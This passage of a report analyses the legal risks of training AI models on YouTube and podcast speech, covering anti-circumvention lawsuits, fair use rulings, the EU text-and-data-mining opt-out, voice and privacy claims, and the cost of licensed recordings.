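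Since December 2024, YouTube creators have been able to let outside companies train on their videos. They can pick companies from a list, which at launch included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, or allow everyone. The setting is off by default, and anyone else who owns rights in the video must also agree. Turning it on doesn't lift YouTube's ban on scraping, so a developer with a creator's permission still needs an approved way to get the file.

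The setting doesn't apply to Google. Everyone who uploads a video gives YouTube a broad licence to copy and adapt it for the business of YouTube and its affiliates, which include Google. In 2025 Google confirmed to CNBC that it trains AI models on YouTube videos, though it said it used only some of them and honoured its agreements with creators and media companies. The licence can't cover rights the uploader never had, such as the rights to a film clip posted without permission.

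In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google was abusing its position by training on YouTube uploads without paying creators or letting them refuse, while barring rival developers from using the same videos.

### Whether downloading from YouTube is illegal

Creators have sued developers mainly under Section 1201, the anti-circumvention law. American authors generally have to register a work with the US Copyright Office before they can sue for infringement, and most YouTubers never register their videos. Courts have generally not required registration for Section 1201 claims. Fair use, the main defence to copyright infringement, may not protect developers against these claims. In 2010, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held that bypassing an access control can be illegal even if no infringement follows, and left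 open whether fair use could excuse the bypassing.

The dispute centres on YouTube's "rolling cipher". Before a video plays, YouTube's player runs a short script, which YouTube changes regularly, to turn a scrambled code into a working address for the media file. Programs such as yt-dlp reproduce this step and save the file.

Whether that breaks the law depends on whether it bypasses an access control or a copy control. *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Hellerstein, 2026), a ruling in record companies' case against the music generator Udio, explains the difference. An access control stops people from reaching a work, and bypassing one is illegal. A copy control lets people reach the work but stops them from copying it. Selling tools to bypass a copy control is illegal, but bypassing one yourself is not.

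Developers say the cipher is only a copy control, since anyone with a browser can watch the video. Nvidia made this argument in a case about its video model Cosmos and added that Congress deliberately left copy controls out of the ban, according to MLex's *Nvidia moves to dismiss amended US DMCA claims over YouTube scraping* (2026). MLex's *YouTube creators oppose Snap motion to dismiss US copyright claims* (2026) reports that creators suing Snap reply that watching a controlled stream is different from having access to the work. The record companies in the Udio case compare the cipher to DVD encryption, which courts have held is illegal to break even though buyers may watch the disc on a licensed player.

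The creators' position has done well so far:

- In a dispute between two YouTubers, a magistrate judge in California found that the cipher qualifies as an access control even though anyone can watch the videos, Slashdot reported in February 2026. The defence had suggested that the footage came from screen recording instead of a downloading tool, but the judge let the claim proceed.
- In April, Hellerstein refused to dismiss the claim against Udio, but said the court needed more evidence about how the cipher works before deciding what kind of control it is.
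- In August, Saylor (2026), a federal judge in Massachusetts, allowed record companies to add a similar claim against Suno, another music generator.
- The same month, a California judge ruled that Snap must face a suit by Ted Entertainment, which runs the h3h3 Productions channel, and other creators, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026). In the complaint, Ted Entertainment (2026) alleges that Snap scraped millions of videos.
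- In October, judges in California reached the same result for Apple, as MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reports, and for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.
- A New York judge then allowed a similar case against the video company Runway, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

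These are early rulings, in which judges mostly assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, and none finds that a developer broke the law. Most of the suits concern models that generate video or music, but a developer who wants only the speech has to get past the same cipher.

Some defendants also dispute the facts. Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reports that Amazon argues the creators have not linked it to the datasets they name and that their case is speculation. OpenAI has also asked a court to dismiss a suit over YouTube downloads, and the creators oppose that request in Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

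Developers could win the argument about the cipher and still lose, because creators could argue that YouTube's limits on automated requests are access controls. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a case about scraping Reddit posts from Google's search results, in which a court found that CAPTCHAs and bot-detection systems can be access controls even when human visitors can see the same material. But a December 2025 decision, described in Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025), found that a crawler doesn't violate Section 1201 by ignoring robots.txt, the file that lists the pages a website's owner wants crawlers to avoid.

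The damages could be very large. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. At an average of 615 seconds a video, OpenAI's reported million hours of YouTube comes to

1 million hours × 3,600 ÷ 615 ≈ 5.9 million videos

If each download counted as one act and every owner joined the case, damages would be between $1.2 billion and $15 billion. Time limits might bar claims over downloads from 2021, and a class action might cover far fewer videos. The risk is still enough to make a developer hesitate to copy a large part of the site.

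### What the fair use rulings leave open

A developer who obtains a recording lawfully still needs permission to train on it, or a legal defence for training without it. In the United States that defence is fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work the developer copied and the effect on its market.

Two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied these factors to language models in June 2025, and both ruled that the training was fair use. *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) concerned books that Anthropic had either bought and scanned or downloaded from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup called training on them "exceedingly transformative". He also approved of the scanning, because each digital copy replaced a printed one that Anthropic had paid for. But Anthropic had also kept more than seven million pirated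 copies in a permanent library, which he ruled it had no right to do. Anthropic later settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

Under the ruling, the source of a recording matters a great deal. Podcasters publish public feeds so that people can download episodes, so a developer who saves one looks more like someone who bought a book than someone who pirated one. A file taken from YouTube against its terms is harder to classify, because YouTube streams the video lawfully, with the creator's consent, but neither YouTube nor the creator has agreed to let the developer keep a copy.

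The authors also didn't claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. That part of the reasoning would probably cover a chatbot trained on transcripts if it filtered out long quotations, but it would not cover a voice model that reproduced a recognisable stretch of a recording.

The second decision, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), is less favorable to developers. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. But ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) reports that he expected such copying to be illegal in many circumstances. He was concerned about market dilution, in which a model produces so much competing material that people buy fewer of the original works,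 even if no output copies any particular work.

Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors' revenge* quotes the judge on the danger to songs and articles as well as books. His theory could fit speech quite well. A model trained on repair videos can answer questions that people would otherwise have watched the videos to answer, and a model trained on audiobooks can narrate new ones at almost no cost. Narrators may have the better case, because they could point to lost jobs and fees. A YouTuber would have to separate the effect of training on transcripts from the effect of training on written advice about the same subject.

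The rulings by Alsup and Chhabria bind only the parties in those cases. The first American appeals court to consider AI training and fair use ruled against the developer, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. The facts were unusual, however. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how contractors for ROSS, a legal search company, used headnotes from its rival Westlaw to write questions for about 25,000 training memos. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law that Westlaw's editors write. The finished tool answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. ROSS advertised it as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

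The court noted that ROSS's tool was not generative, since it could only return existing text, so the opinion doesn't settle whether a developer may train a chatbot on transcripts. Speech products that compete directly with their training material are most at risk. A company that trained a narration service on a rival's audiobooks would be in much the same position as ROSS. A general chatbot trained on transcripts of a million videos has a better argument that it serves a different purpose.

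The decision may also extend protection to fairly plain factual language. The court found Westlaw's headnotes original enough for copyright even though editors generally follow the wording of the court opinions. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect an expression when an idea can be stated in very few ways. The doctrine could leave anyone free to use a sentence such as a mechanic's instruction to loosen a bolt before lifting the car. But a whole recorded lesson normally contains enough choices of wording and order to qualify for protection.

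### The European opt-out

EU law has a written exception for text and data mining rather than a case-by-case defence. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for this purpose, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. The exception covers sound recordings and broadcasts as well as text. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Research organisations and cultural institutions have a separate exception for scientific research, which rights holders can't opt out of.

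It isn't clear how a YouTuber should opt out. YouTube's setting for third-party training is off by default, but a creator who has never opened it may not have "expressly" reserved their rights. A written opt-out may also fail if it isn't machine-readable. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled that a photo agency's plain-language notice from 2021 didn't meet that standard. That could change as software gets better at reading such notices.

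The exception also doesn't clearly permit downloads from YouTube. European law protects both copy controls and access controls, so the distinction between them that might protect developers in the United States would help much less in Europe. In 2023, a Hamburg court treated YouTube's rolling cipher as a protected measure in a case against the company that hosted the website of youtube-dl, the predecessor of yt-dlp. Podcasts in public feeds fit the exception better, as long as their publishers haven't opted out.

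### Speakers' voices and personal data

Copyright gives speakers little control over their voices. In the United States, it protects the actual sounds in a recording but doesn't prohibit close imitations, so speakers rely on state laws and contracts.

Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, tested these laws by suing Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices. They had recorded scripts for anonymous clients on the freelance site Fiverr for $1,200 and $400, and later found Lovo selling what they say are clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their claim that training on the recordings infringed copyright, but let them plead it again. He allowed their claim for breach of contract to proceed, along with claims under New York laws that protect people from commercial use of their voices and from deceptive business practices.

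David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, sued Google in January 2026 over the male voice in NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations. Greene says the voice imitates his. Google says it belongs to a professional actor it paid. The case shows how hard it can be to prove that a voice came from a particular person's recordings, especially for someone with thousands of hours on the air and a style that other presenters share.

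Transcription avoids most of this, because a language model trained on text can't reproduce anyone's voice, but privacy law still applies. Under the EU's data protection rules, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, and so is a transcript that names someone, so a developer needs a legal basis for using either. Companies usually claim a "legitimate interest", which regulators weigh against the interests of the people concerned. In May 2025 a court in Cologne accepted this argument and declined to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts, but training on private calls would be much harder to justify.

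Developers probably fear Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act more than any other American law. It requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint, and lets people sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional. A plain recording isn't a voiceprint, but developers often use software that turns each voice into a list of numbers to work out who is speaking when. Plaintiffs can argue that those numbers identify a person. A suit filed in December 2025 makes this kind of claim against Fireflies.ai, whose assistant records and transcribes online meetings.

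Wiretapping laws also make private recordings harder to use. In a 2025 case against Otter.ai, which offers a similar assistant, the plaintiff says the company recorded people who weren't its customers and used their conversations to train its software. California generally requires everyone on a confidential call to agree to the recording. WhatsApp's encrypted messages and calls are therefore difficult to use legally, even if someone finds a way to collect them.

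### Recordings with permission

Open datasets don't reliably avoid these problems, because their licences may not reflect the restrictions on the recordings they contain. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre et al., 2024) is an audit of nearly 4,000 public datasets, 95 of which contain speech, by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that traces where training data comes from. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets came with non-commercial restrictions. Putting a permissive licence on a collection of YouTube clips doesn't change the terms attached to the clips.

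Some recordings do have permission from the start. YouTube lets uploaders choose a Creative Commons licence that allows anyone to reuse a video if they credit its creator. The dataset YODAS, which Manakul and colleagues used in part for SODA, draws on about 500,000 hours of such videos. The Common Pile covers another 470,000 hours, from channels picked by hand because people sometimes attach open licences to work they don't own. VoxPopuli adds 400,000 hours from the European Parliament. Ignoring any overlap,

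(500,000 + 470,000 + 400,000) hours × 11,250 tokens an hour ≈ 15 billion tokens

This is an upper bound for these three collections, since not all of the YouTube audio is speech. The licence covers only copyright, so YouTube's ban on automated downloads still applies to Creative Commons videos.

Developers can pay for more recordings. Reuters reported in 2024 that buyers were paying $100 to $300 an hour for longer films and about a tenth of a cent per word for text. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that AI companies were offering YouTubers and other creators $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished footage. Later that year, an app called Neon paid people 30 cents a minute to let it record their phone calls and sell the recordings to AI companies. It went offline within days of becoming popular, after a security flaw exposed users' calls and transcripts.

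The table converts these prices to the cost of a trillion transcript tokens, assuming 89 million hours of continuous talk.

| What the developer buys | Price per hour | Cost of 1 trillion transcript tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Words, at the price of written text | $9 | $0.8 billion |
| Phone calls, at 30 cents a minute | $18 | $1.6 billion |
| Unpublished creator footage | $60–240 | $5–21 billion |
| Longer films | $100–300 | $9–27 billion |

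Video prices are too high for a developer who wants only text, because buyers pay them for pictures that are useful for training video models, and much of the footage may contain no speech. The price of written text is a better guide to what a transcript is worth, and at $9 an hour, a YouTuber with 100 hours of videos would earn $900. Many wouldn't bother to sign a contract for that. YouTube could make such deals practical by handling permissions and payments for everyone, but that would help Google's competitors.

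Paying for permission would still be much cheaper than losing a case. At $1 to $4 a minute, licensing a video of average length would cost $10 to $41, while damages for bypassing its protection would be at least $200. However, permission costs far more than transcription.

### How much each developer can use

Epoch AI assumed that copyright would not remove much public audio. That is reasonable for podcasts, since developers can download them without bypassing anything and both California decisions on language models favoured training. It is a poor assumption for the soundtracks of online videos, which Epoch AI left out of its count. The main legal risk for those is the anti-circumvention law, which a developer could violate even if training on the videos was fair use.

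Rights holders think the copyright risk is much greater. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* argues that Alsup gave too little attention to market harm. In a brief supporting Thomson Reuters against ROSS, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity argues that training data already has an established licensing market, which unlicensed copying undermines. Each new deal to license footage or recordings strengthens this argument.

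The argument about lost training fees can become circular, because owners lose a fee only if the law entitles them to one, which is what the court has to decide. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected lost training fees as a harm for this reason, while the trial judge in the ROSS case had counted harm to a potential market for training data against the company. The market dilution argument avoids the circularity because it concerns sales of the original kind of work. It is the stronger argument for rights holders, though they would need evidence that models trained on speech reduce the audience for recordings.

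The amount of recorded speech that may be used for training differs greatly between Google and other developers. The table uses the middle estimate of 11 trillion transcript tokens for YouTube and 1.2 trillion for podcasts. It leaves out TikTok, whose owner also takes a broad licence from uploaders, and broadcast archives, which developers would have to license one at a time.

| Developer and legal outcome | Recordings available without new deals | Transcript tokens |
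|---|---|---|
| Google, if its licence covers training and training on podcasts is fair use | YouTube and podcasts | 12 trillion |
| Others, if both downloading from YouTube and training are lawful | YouTube and podcasts | 12 trillion |
| Others, if downloading from YouTube is illegal but training is fair use | Podcasts and open collections | 1.2 trillion |
| Others, if training also needs permission | Open collections | about 15 billion |

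If courts ruled against Google's rivals on downloading, they would therefore lose about nine-tenths of this speech. If the rivals also lost on fair use, they would have about a thousandth left. Google would keep most of its supply in either case, unless competition regulators intervened or creators showed that its licence doesn't cover training. These figures measure how much speech a cautious company could use, not how much companies have already taken. A developer in a country with weaker enforcement may ignore the American cases.

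*Yout v. RIAA* is the case most likely to settle the question of downloads. Yout, a site that saves YouTube videos, is asking for a court declaration that it doesn't break Section 1201. Van der Sar's *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (2025) summarises the dispute as one between the right to watch a stream and the right to download a copy. Yout lost in 2022 and appealed to the Second Circuit, which covers New York. The appeal was still pending in April 2026, when TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees* described the status of the cipher as the key issue. A Second Circuit decision would bind the judges in the Udio and Runway cases, but the California courts, where creators have sued Snap, Apple and ByteDance, could still reach the opposite conclusion.

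Developers and rights holders both need an appeals court to rule on whether training a generative model is fair use. More trial decisions may come first. The court in the *Mosaic* case over language models scheduled a hearing for October 30, 2026, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), which supports the developers. But these cases involve books and headnotes, which are written works. A court considering transcripts would also have to decide whether turning speech into text is itself fair use, and whether it matters that the developer deleted the audio afterwards.
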